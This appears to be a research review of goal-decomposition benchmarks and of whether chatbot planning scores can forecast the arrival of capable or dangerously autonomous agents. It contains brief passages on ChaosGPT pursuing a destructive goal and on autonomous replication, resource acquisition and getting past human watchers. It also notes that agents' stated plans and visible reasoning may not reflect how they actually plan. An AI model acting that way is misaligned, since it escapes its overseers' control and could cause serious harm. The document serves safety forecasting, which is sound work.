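# Tracking Goal Decomposition in Chatbots as an Early Indicator of Agentic Capability

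## What goal decomposition is and why it might warn of capable agents

Goal decomposition is the ability to break a stated goal into smaller subtasks that a person or a machine can carry out, and to identify their order and dependencies. People do it when they plan a house move, and AI researchers have tried to build it into programs since the 1950s. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do it in plain text whenever a user asks for a plan. Collecting and grading those plans takes much less time and effort than setting a model to work on a real task for hours and checking what it did, which is why the skill has drawn interest as an early indicator. If models learn to plan long jobs before they can finish them, a rising planning score might be an early sign that systems able to work on their own are coming, including systems that could do harm.

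Take the goal of giving a dinner for eight people on Saturday. One decomposition has five subtasks:

1. Ask the guests whether they can come and what they cannot eat.
2. Choose a menu (needs 1).
3. Buy the ingredients (needs 2).
4. Borrow enough chairs (needs 1).
5. Cook the meal (needs 3).

Each line is a subgoal, a smaller goal that serves the larger one. A plan is the chosen steps and their order, before anyone carries them out. More than one plan works here because the chairs depend only on the guest list. Of the 120 ways to order the five subtasks, four respect every dependency. Execution is carrying out the steps correctly, which includes keeping track of what is already done. A host who writes a correct list and then buys the rice twice has failed at execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between planning and execution,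 and adds knowledge as a third component, meaning information about the kinds of step and how to combine them.

A chatbot is a language model that answers in text and does not act on an environment, so it can list the subtasks of planning a party but cannot carry them out. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. For example, it can email the guests, read their replies and order food to match. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called the scaffold, or harness, and it sometimes supplies the plan too. If a programmer has written the five subtasks into a party-planning app, the model inside the app doesn't need to decompose the goal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.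 They consider it an unsolved problem to measure how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

A common measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Estimating the time horizon requires many tasks with known human times.

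### From means-ends analysis to hierarchical plans

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any problem that a user could describe to it in a suitable form. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal. *Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Spector, reproduces Newell and Simon's example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that the car needs one, so the parent needs a telephone.

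Working through subgoals one at a time fails when they interfere with each other, as in a puzzle Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that first puts A on B must separate them to get B onto C. If it first puts B on C, A ends up under both blocks. The solution has to interleave work on the two subgoals. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) proposed representing a plan as a partial ordering of actions, in which the planner fixes an order only where it has a reason to. The dinner list has this form, since the step involving the chairs has no fixed place in the order.

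Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, and its successors also worked by levels, an approach now known as hierarchical task networks. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) describe the procedure in *AI Planning*. The planner uses a known method to replace an action too large to perform directly with smaller ones, and continues until only primitive actions remain, which it treats as directly executable. One such system, NONLIN, planned the overhaul of electricity turbines. People had to describe the possible actions for every new field of application, so much of the skill at decomposition came from the engineers' descriptions.

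### Prompted plans and the Auto-GPT wave

Language models reversed this situation. They had absorbed descriptions of nearly every everyday task, but nobody had given them a list of primitive actions. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave models one worked example and the name of one of 88 household tasks, such as "make breakfast", and asked for the steps. Ten human judges decided whether each plan would complete its task. They approved plans from the largest version of GPT-3 77.86% of the time and plans written by people 70.05% of the time, but the people had worked in a restrictive graphical interface, which favors the model in this comparison. However, only 7.79% of the GPT-3 plans would run in a simulated home, where every step must name a permitted action and the fridge must be open before anyone can take milk from it.

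The gap is partly between the model's ability to decompose goals and its ability to execute them, but much of it came from the lack of an interface to turn the model's phrases into permitted actions. When Huang and colleagues added software that translated each phrase into the nearest permitted action, along with better-matched examples, the share of runnable plans rose to 73.05% with no change to the model itself, while the judges' approval fell to 66.13%.

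Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that addresses this problem for a kitchen robot. For each of the robot's skills, SayCan multiplies two probabilities: the language model's estimate that the skill is a useful next step, and a separately trained estimate that the skill will succeed from the robot's current state. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, then the calculation repeats. Across 101 tasks, SayCan performed nearly twice as well as versions without the second estimate. Replacing only the language model with a better one also improved the robot's performance, and an indicator based on chatbots would need this sort of link.

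Meanwhile, prompting researchers used decomposition to get better answers from models that only wrote text. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first splits a problem into easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the method scored 99.7%, while chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without a separate decomposition, scored 16.2%. Eight worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to split the problems, so it did not do this unaided. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, groups the method with decomposed prompting, which uses a specialised prompt for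 each subproblem, and successive prompting, which chooses each subproblem only after the previous ones have been answered.

The next step was to let the model do the whole job. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. The user typed in a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals, and the program broke the work into smaller tasks and attempted them using web browsing and file tools. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents could write task lists but seldom finished them, because they invented facts, built on their own mistakes and fell into loops. Developers attributed the loops to memory, since the program could not keep track of what it had already done and began the same subtask again. That is a failure of execution as defined above, and a more detailed task list would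 not have fixed it.

### The hypothesis and its three conditions

The hypothesis is that, across successive models, goal decomposition scores measured on the chatbot alone rise before the performance of agents built on those models does, and that adding these scores improves a forecast of agent performance that already accounts for the models' general capability.

Goal decomposition might give early warning of capable agents for two reasons. The weaker one is that testers can question a chatbot before anyone has built a working agent on it. This lead time may be short, since Auto-GPT appeared only weeks after the model it used. The stronger reason is that a plan may take a dozen lines to write but hundreds of actions to carry out, and small error rates compound over those actions. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 100-step task about 37%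 of the time. Models could therefore plan well for several generations before they can finish what they plan. However, when capable agents arrive depends on the error rate per step, which a decomposition score does not measure.

Three conditions have to hold, and each can fail without the others.

**Decomposition can be measured separately from execution.** Favourable evidence would be models that score differently on the two skills, with scores that hold steady when only the wording of the goal changes. Some evidence of this kind exists. In one task, Zhou and colleagues had a model join the last letters of a list of words. It split lists of any length into the right sub-lists 100% of the time, but its final answers fell from 94% correct for four words to 74% for twelve, mostly because it dropped or added a letter while joining. The decomposition in this task was trivial, however. Sinha and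 colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge, leaving them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Among models that were almost perfect on the first turn, even the best fell below 50% within 15 turns. These models had to answer without reasoning first; models that reasoned before answering lasted far longer.

This condition would be in doubt if graders could not tell a good plan from a plausible one, or if scores depended mainly on how familiar the goal was. Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes just rephrased the task, offering "Go to bed" as the whole plan for "Go to sleep", and that judges sometimes accepted it. A task list requested in a chat window might also be a poor sample of how the same model plans as an agent. In successive prompting, the model never has a complete plan before it starts work, and an agent trained directly on finished tasks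 may end up with its planning spread through its actions.

A decomposition score can give early warning only if it rises before agent performance does. The evidence for this would be a dated series, covering several model families, in which decomposition passes a fixed level and agents pass a corresponding level later, after a fairly regular delay. If the two rise together, the score gives no warning, however strongly they correlate. A score can also rise too soon. In the household study, judges already rated the largest GPT-3's plans above the human-written ones in January 2022, fourteen months before Auto-GPT's agents were getting stuck in loops. An indicator built on those ratings would have had almost no room left to rise during the years that mattered. A test meant to give warning therefore has to be hard enough to avoid saturation, the state in which the best models score so high that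 the test no longer distinguishes them.

**The score adds information beyond general capability.** Models that get better at planning usually get better at most other things as well, and researchers can compress scores from many benchmarks into a general capability factor, a single number that accounts for most of the differences between models. Write *G* for that factor, *D* for the decomposition score and *A* for the performance of agents at a later date. In the simplest form,

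*A* = *a* + *bG* + *cD* + error.

The condition holds if *c* is reliably above zero and *D* improves forecasts for models left out of the fit. It fails if *c* falls to zero once *G* is in the equation, in which case a forecaster can just use the general score. SayCan's improvement with a better language model does not settle the matter, because that model was presumably better at many things. The household study weakly suggests that the skill depends on more than model size. Judges approved 63% of the plans from a 2.5-billion-parameter version of Codex, a model trained on code, and 49% of those from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The standard errors are seven and eight points, so the difference may be due to chance.

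### Practical agents and dangerous ones

"Capable" can mean practically useful or dangerously autonomous, and a forecaster has to choose between the two meanings. A practical agent finishes useful work often enough and cheaply enough that people would rather use it than do the job themselves. Auto-GPT was too unreliable to meet this standard, and too expensive, because every step required another paid call to GPT-4. A dangerously autonomous agent can pursue goals over long periods without human help, in ways that could cause serious harm or resist correction. Soon after Auto-GPT appeared, someone gave a copy of it, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. The program could divide its goal into tasks, but it was nowhere near able to carry them out.

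An indicator may work for one of these outcomes but not the other, partly because they require different levels of reliability. A bookkeeping agent that ruins one set of accounts in ten is useless to a firm. But an AI system attempting autonomous replication (obtaining resources and running copies of itself without human help) might need to succeed only once and might be able to try many times. A 50% time horizon, or any score tuned to match commercial usefulness, could therefore give a late warning of autonomous replication.

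The source of the plan also matters. A company can write the steps into the scaffold, as with the party-planning app, so that even a mediocre planner is useful in practice. A system acting without human help has to find its own steps, and find new ones when somebody blocks the old. This argument suggests that decomposition is closer to being a requirement for dangerous autonomy than for practical work. It is far from sufficient, because such a system would also have to acquire money and computing power, understand its own situation and get past the people watching it, none of which a test about dinner parties measures.

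Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A firm that trusts a premature signal and buys agents too early loses some money, while a regulator or laboratory that misses the approach of dangerous autonomy may be unable to undo the harm. Even if a single decomposition score tracked both outcomes equally well, the regulator or laboratory ought to act at a lower score than the firm.

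## Scoring how well a model breaks a goal into steps

To score a decomposition, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a correct step. Researchers have compared the model's steps with a reference plan, run them in a simulator, or asked a person or another model whether the plan would work. The choice matters because models that score nearly the same under one method can score far apart under another.

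### Matching a reference plan

The usual way to compare two plans is to treat each as a graph, with the steps as nodes and the dependencies as links between them. Precision is the share of the model's steps that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's steps that appear in the model's plan. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar (2024), in *Advancing Agentic Systems*, apply the same formula to steps, to links and to the choice of tools.

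If the last step in the earlier dinner for eight example is changed to "cook and serve the meal", which needs both the chairs and the ingredients, the reference now has five steps and five links: guests to menu, menu to shopping, guests to chairs, shopping to meal and chairs to meal. Say a model forgets the chairs and adds "decorate the room" before the meal instead. Four of its five steps are right, so precision and recall are both 4/5 and the step F1 is 0.80. Three of its four links are right, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and the link F1 is 0.67. The link score is lower because forgetting the chairs loses two links but only one step.

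Suppose another model proposes to ask the guests, order food from a caterer, borrow the chairs and serve the meal. This plan is sound, and it has four steps and four links. If a lenient grader accepts "serve the meal" as a match for the last step of the reference, three steps and two links match, giving a step F1 of 0.67 and a link F1 of 0.44. Both scores are lower than those of the earlier plan, which leaves the guests without chairs.

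Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by writing the answer before the question. For *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) drew up graphs of software tools, with a link wherever one tool could follow another. They sampled small pieces of these graphs and had GPT-4 write a user request that each piece would satisfy, along with the steps. The benchmark has 17,331 samples. The tested model must write the steps in words, choose and connect the tools, and fill in each tool's settings. *TaskBench* scores the written steps with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases they share with the reference. GPT-4 led the other models by about 10% on this measure.

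The tool graph is scored on steps and links, as in the dinner example. With 23 AI tools from the company Hugging Face, GPT-4 scored 81.54 for tools and 54.70 for links, out of 100. With 40 everyday services, such as web search and shopping, it scored 96.91 and 80.53. The links may have been easier to get right in the everyday set because any service can follow any other, so the right order depends only on the wording of the request.

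Shen and colleagues report that their scores agree strongly with human evaluation (an average rank correlation of 0.89 by one measure and 0.78 by another). The reference answers are less reliable. Three experts rated 50 samples for how well the tool graph fitted the request, and the average was 3.66 out of 5. Models probably lose some points on this test because of flaws in the reference answers.

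WorFBench allows more variation in the order of steps, but it still lowers the score when the steps themselves differ from the reference. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2,146 test tasks, which include tool use, household chores, mathematics and how-to questions. A small language model turns each step into a vector, and a step counts as a match if its vector is close enough to that of a reference step. The grader then compares the model's order with up to 20 valid orders of the reference steps (the dinner list has three) and keeps the best result. A separate graph score counts the steps in the largest piece that the two graphs have in common. The dinner plan without chairs would get 0.80 on both scores, and the catered dinner 0.67.

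GPT-4 scored 67.32 for steps in order and 52.47 for the graph. This is strange because GPT-4 helped write the references. But it had known solutions to work from then, and when it had to plan from scratch, it reproduced only about half of the structure. Qiao and colleagues conclude that models are far from expert planners. That may have been true in 2024, but the score doesn't distinguish bad plans from good plans that differ from the reference.

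The WorFBench training experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the score as an indicator. After training on the benchmark's own examples, Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, went from 43.69 to 70.38 on the graph score, far ahead of GPT-4. On database tasks it had not trained on, it scored only 48.72, against 54.36 for GPT-4. Much of the improvement must have come from learning how the benchmark's reference answers break up a task. If developers trained for a public decomposition score, it could rise in the same way with little change in how well their models plan.

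### Running the steps in a simulator

Scoring plans in a simulator requires no reference plan, because any plan that reaches the goal counts. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for household tasks and scores subgoal decomposition as one of four separate modules. The model receives the starting state and the goal in a formal language and writes a list of intermediate states. For cleaning a stained fridge, it might write that the cloth is wet, the robot is holding it, the robot is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. A search program then looks for actions that lead from each state to the next, and the simulator runs them. If several sequences of actions fit the plan, the score is based on the best one.

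This design comes close to meeting the first condition for the indicator, that decomposition can be measured separately from execution. The search program picks the actions, so a model that plans well but chooses actions poorly doesn't score lower for it. Li and colleagues also limit the number of actions per subgoal, so except on very short tasks, a model can't just restate the goal and leave the rest to the search program.

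They tested 18 models in two simulators, VirtualHome (338 tasks averaging 8.8 actions) and BEHAVIOR (100 tasks averaging 14.6). The table shows some of the results beside WorFBench scores for the same models. All scores are out of 100, and they are out of date because the models are from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | WorFBench graph score (Qiao and colleagues) | VirtualHome subgoals (Li and colleagues) | BEHAVIOR subgoals (Li and colleagues) |
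|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.0 | 69.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5 | 85.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5 | 89.1 | 39.0 |
| o1-preview | 51.6 | 89.4 | 60.0 |

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its scores on WorFBench and VirtualHome didn't stand out from those of earlier models, but on BEHAVIOR it scored 60.0, 21 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11 ahead of the next best model, GPT-4o. (A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives o1-preview 57.0.) With only 100 tasks, the standard error on each score is about five points, so the lead over GPT-4o could be partly luck. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the table doesn't prove that simulators distinguish models better. But it does show that VirtualHome was close to saturation in 2024, while models could still improve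 a lot on the longer BEHAVIOR tasks.

Most failures on BEHAVIOR were missing steps, such as not opening a box before taking something out of it. Missing steps caused 59% of the plans from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 25% of those from o1-preview to fail. The reference methods would also penalize these errors, but no more than they penalize a harmless difference in wording.

Another result gives some reason to doubt that models learn to break a goal into subgoals before they learn to work out the detailed actions. In a separate module, Li and colleagues asked for the full list of actions instead of the subgoals. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview succeeded on 81% of tasks when listing actions and 60% when listing subgoals, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 60% and 39%. On VirtualHome, o1-preview did better with subgoals (89.4%) than with actions (65.2%). Li and colleagues conclude that decomposition is as complex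 as listing the actions. Both modules test written plans, so the results don't show whether decomposition comes before successful action in a real environment.

The more recent results mostly show how much scores depend on the way testers question the model. Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, gave the VirtualHome tasks to two small models, OpenPangu-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They drew five answers instead of one, threw out any that broke the format and chose the most common plan among the rest. Success on subgoal decomposition rose from 40.63% to 73.33% for OpenPangu and from 57.99% to 63.02% for Qwen, so OpenPangu overtook Qwen with no change to the models or prompts. These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its introduction mentions a maximum gain in task success of only 7.3%, which doesn't fit, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, scores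 collected over several years would mean little unless the testers held this sort of elicitation constant, or pushed it as far as it would go for every model.

*ReCAPA* (2026) reports newer figures for a specially built system, also called ReCAPA, that checks its actions against its subgoals and overall plan as it goes. The system reached success rates of 72.2% on BEHAVIOR and 70.5% on VirtualHome, compared with 59.3% and 60.1% without the hierarchical part of this checking. These figures don't measure subgoal decomposition separately, so they can't extend the series in the table.

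The benchmark remains in use. The organizers' retrospective, *EAI Report*, describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that had subgoal decomposition as one of its four parts. Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026) announced another with the same four parts. The 2026 competition ranks teams by a weighted score over all the parts, so a forecaster would need the subgoal results separately.

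The main drawback of simulators is that somebody has to build them. They exist for kitchens and living rooms, but not for reorganizing a hospital department. Tasks that consist of software calls are easier to score because the software can serve as its own simulator. *FlowMind* (2026) introduces FlowBench, a benchmark that runs each workflow on test cases and checks only whether the output is correct. However, the result depends on the choice of tools and settings as well as the decomposition. Formally defined planning problems allow even stricter checks, because a program can verify the whole plan.

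### Asking a judge

Human judges can assess almost any plan, including the catered dinner, without a reference or a simulator, but they are slow, expensive and fairly lenient. In the household study by Huang and colleagues, judges approved most of GPT-3's plans, although few would run in the simulated home. A language model is a much cheaper judge, but it may miss the same errors as the model it is grading. Qiao and colleagues avoided relying on GPT-4 as a judge, citing hallucination and ambiguity. A survey of agent workflows, *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), warns that a workflow can look plausible and still run badly, and recommends reporting plan quality separately from task results.

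A plan is easier to judge when the judge can also see how an agent carried it out. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks on websites. After each run, GPT-5.2-Codex looked at the actions and screenshots and decided which of the agent's subgoals had been met. Runs that met more of their subgoals were more likely to succeed (rank correlation 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the subgoals were at least moderately good milestones. But an agent can also miss good subgoals by clicking the wrong button, so this measure mixes decomposition with execution and would be a poor choice for the chatbot side of the forecast.

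A simulator with long tasks seems the best of these options for an early-warning indicator. It accepts unusual plans and catches missing steps, and can do so without testing how well the model acts. Reference matching takes little effort and is worth keeping as a second measure if the references stay secret. Judges are most useful for goals that no simulator covers, and researchers should check a sample of their verdicts against the results of plans that someone has tried to carry out.

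### When explicit decomposition pays

A decomposition score is of little use to a forecaster unless better decomposition leads to better work. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using decomposition with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In the implicit methods, the model plans and answers in a single response, while in the explicit methods it writes a plan or takes a step in one call and continues in later calls.

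Explicit decomposition helped most when a task had separate parts. On a creative writing test where each story must include the answers to five trivia questions, a graph-shaped plan scored 64.3, against 49.6 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one response. On school mathematics problems, the graph-shaped plan did slightly worse than step-by-step reasoning, scoring 90.8 against 93.5. For programming, alternating between planning and acting worked best, scoring 89.9 against 86.2.

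The graph method used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that users pay for) as the implicit methods. A simpler method with a separate plan used ten times as many on the writing test. Liu and colleagues then built a system that picks a method for each problem and switches to another if the answer looks doubtful. It ended up using an implicit method about 85% of the time.

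They also varied the sizes of the model that wrote the plan and the model that carried it out. A bigger executor improved the results much more than a bigger planner did. This suggests that execution limits the system more than planning does, which would count against a forecast based on decomposition. However, the experiment used only mathematics problems, where writing a separate plan had brought little or no benefit.

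Results from agents that operate phones are similarly mixed. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), removing decomposition from a multi-part agent lowered its success rate by 26.1 percentage points on one set of tasks, but decomposition brought no significant benefit on short tasks that fit on a single screen. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote subgoals for other agents without seeing the screen. On five of ten app categories, the success rate rose from 37.8% to 40.9%. The subgoals turned 265 failures into successes and 193 successes into failures. Across all ten categories, they raised or lowered the success rate by a few percentage points, depending on the agent and the category.

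A model can also lack the information it needs to break a goal into steps at the start. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a robot agent that combines decomposition with a record of its progress and written descriptions of what it sees. This agent raised success from 49.3% to 58.3% on a navigation test, but only from 32.3% to 34.0% on Habitat, where many instructions depend on what the robot finds. For example, a robot told to bring the red cup unless it is dirty can't choose its next step until it has seen the cup. A test that requires a complete plan in advance will tend to miss planning that depends on what the robot finds.

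### What training for decomposition gained

Training can show whether a lack of decomposition was holding a model back, whereas prompting shows whether a plan helps the model as it is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *D-CORE* that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did well on single tool requests but badly in conversations that needed several. In those conversations its reasoning was long, with a lot of second-guessing and hardly any splitting of the task, a pattern they named lazy reasoning.

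Their remedy had two stages. First, they showed the model correct solutions, had it divide each task into subtasks and solve them one by one, and joined the results into 40,000 training examples. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct tool use and adding an incentive to keep its reasoning varied. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 63.8% on the multi-turn part of a standard tool-use test, and from 29.0% to 47.6% on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. The share of errors in the multi-turn tasks due to lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%.

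Reinforcement learning without the decomposition examples helped far less than the full method, lowering the multi-turn score by 6.2 points and raising the τ-bench score by 2.5. The full method barely changed scores on simpler requests, as we would expect if decomposition had been the missing skill. But the training examples also contained correct tool calls, so some of the gain may come from practice at execution. The result is good evidence that decomposition matters for agents of this size, but it doesn't show whether a decomposition score would have predicted the improvement.

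### How the score goes wrong

A step can read well but be too vague to be useful. "Make the necessary arrangements" would fit almost any plan for a dinner, and a judge might let it pass. Qiao and colleagues found that GPT-4's typical errors included vague steps and steps too large to carry out directly. Measuring word overlap doesn't reliably catch vague steps, because they can share most of their words with precise ones. Requiring every step to name an action and a condition that shows when it is finished would help. For example, anyone can check whether "Borrow four chairs from the neighbors by Friday" was done.

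Prompts can supply the structure that the test is supposed to measure. *TaskBench* and WorFBench both give the model a list of tools or actions to choose from, and WorFBench adds two worked examples. Xu, Huang and Zhang put rules into their prompts, such as the rule that a character must be next to an object before using it. Such help raised scores in the D-CORE experiments, where Qwen3-8B split tasks successfully 73.8% of the time unaided, 89.1% when it could see a correct solution, and 93.2% when it also had worked examples.

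In the extreme case, the model does no decomposition. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to divide logic puzzles into small overlapping groups of conditions, and showed the model one group at a time. The share of puzzles solved rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B, but the algorithm did the decomposition. An indicator should therefore include a score with no worked examples or hints about structure, even if the testers also publish a higher score with help.

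The hardest problem is that a model may not follow the plan it writes. Agents depart from their stated plans, and visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models plan. A decomposition score could therefore stay flat for a year while the planning that matters for agents improves undetected.

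## Testing planning on problems with checkable answers

Researchers in automated planning write problems with rules so exact that a program can check every step of any plan. Since 2022 they have given these problems to language models. The early models solved almost none, but by 2026 the best ones solved about as many as the strongest specialized planning programs. Forecasters can therefore use one kind of test for every generation of models from GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

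### How a formal planning problem works

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. Planning researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain (the actions and kinds of fact that many problems share), and another describes the objects, initial state and goal of a single problem.

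In the Blocksworld domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Sussman's puzzle is a Blocksworld problem that can be solved in six actions. It starts with C on A and B beside them, and ends with A on B and B on C.

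| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C and clear; C is not clear; the hand is empty |
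| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B and clear; B is not clear; the hand is empty |

A validator such as the program VAL checks a plan in the same way. Starting from the initial state, it checks the preconditions of each action, stops if one doesn't hold, and otherwise updates the facts. After the last action, it compares the state with the goal. A plan that starts by picking up A fails at the first action because C is on top of A, and VAL can report that reason. A plan that picks up B and puts it straight back before step 1 wastes two actions but still passes, because a validator, like a simulator, checks plans without a reference plan.

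Planning researchers distinguish satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts, from optimal planning, where only a shortest plan does. The shortest plan here takes six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

### Why researchers concluded that models could not plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a test for language models. It contains 600 generated Blocksworld problems and describes the rules in plain English. After seeing one solved example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. GPT-4 also struggled with simpler questions. Given a state and a list of actions, it worked out the resulting state only 31.8% of the time. Part of its trouble was therefore in keeping track of where the blocks were, however well it understood which subgoal to pursue first.

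These were small problems with three to five blocks. In the companion study *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 wrote a valid plan. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score only from 1% to about 20%.

The same study then disguised the problems by changing the names but not the rules. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "hand empty" became "harmony". Drew McDermott had introduced this trick at a planning competition in 1998 to check that the entries didn't depend on knowing the domain. A classical planner (a program that searches for a plan using only the formal rules) does equally well on both versions. GPT-4, given no solved example, produced 210 correct plans out of 600 on the original problems but only one on the disguised version. When the names were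 random strings, it solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the apparent planning was probably pattern matching.

That was a reasonable reading of GPT-4's results, but obfuscation is a weaker test than it looks. The drop shows that a model uses the meanings of the words. People do too, and the study tested them only on the ordinary version, so it didn't measure how much obfuscation would hurt their scores. The size of the drop also varies a lot between models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in the same 40 problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 67.5% with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced, a much smaller drop than GPT-4's.

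Scores rose sharply with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Until then, Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on the 600 ordinary problems, at 62.6%, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of them. It also solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings, where earlier models had scored close to zero.

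They still didn't consider o1-preview a reliable planner. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that need at least 20 steps. When they made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost about $42 per 100 problems.

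### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026 to add newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, for a total of 360. The domains include Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Sokoban (pushing boxes), Miconic (delivering elevator passengers), and Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies). The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

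Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to do the search. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
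| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition, so they are strong planners to compare against. The best language models can now plan, at least on problems of this type. Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Weaker models may still fail completely when the names change. *EvoPlan* (2026), a study of robot planning with open models that run on local hardware, reports 0% for direct planning by a language model on both disguised versions of Blocksworld.

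Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less certain. Gemini solved 45 more problems than the planner across four of the domains and 34 fewer across the other four, so the planner might well come out ahead on another set of 360 problems. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack (44 problems against 23), and worst on Rovers (16 against 31), where several planetary rovers have to divide the work. A user who chose the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems.

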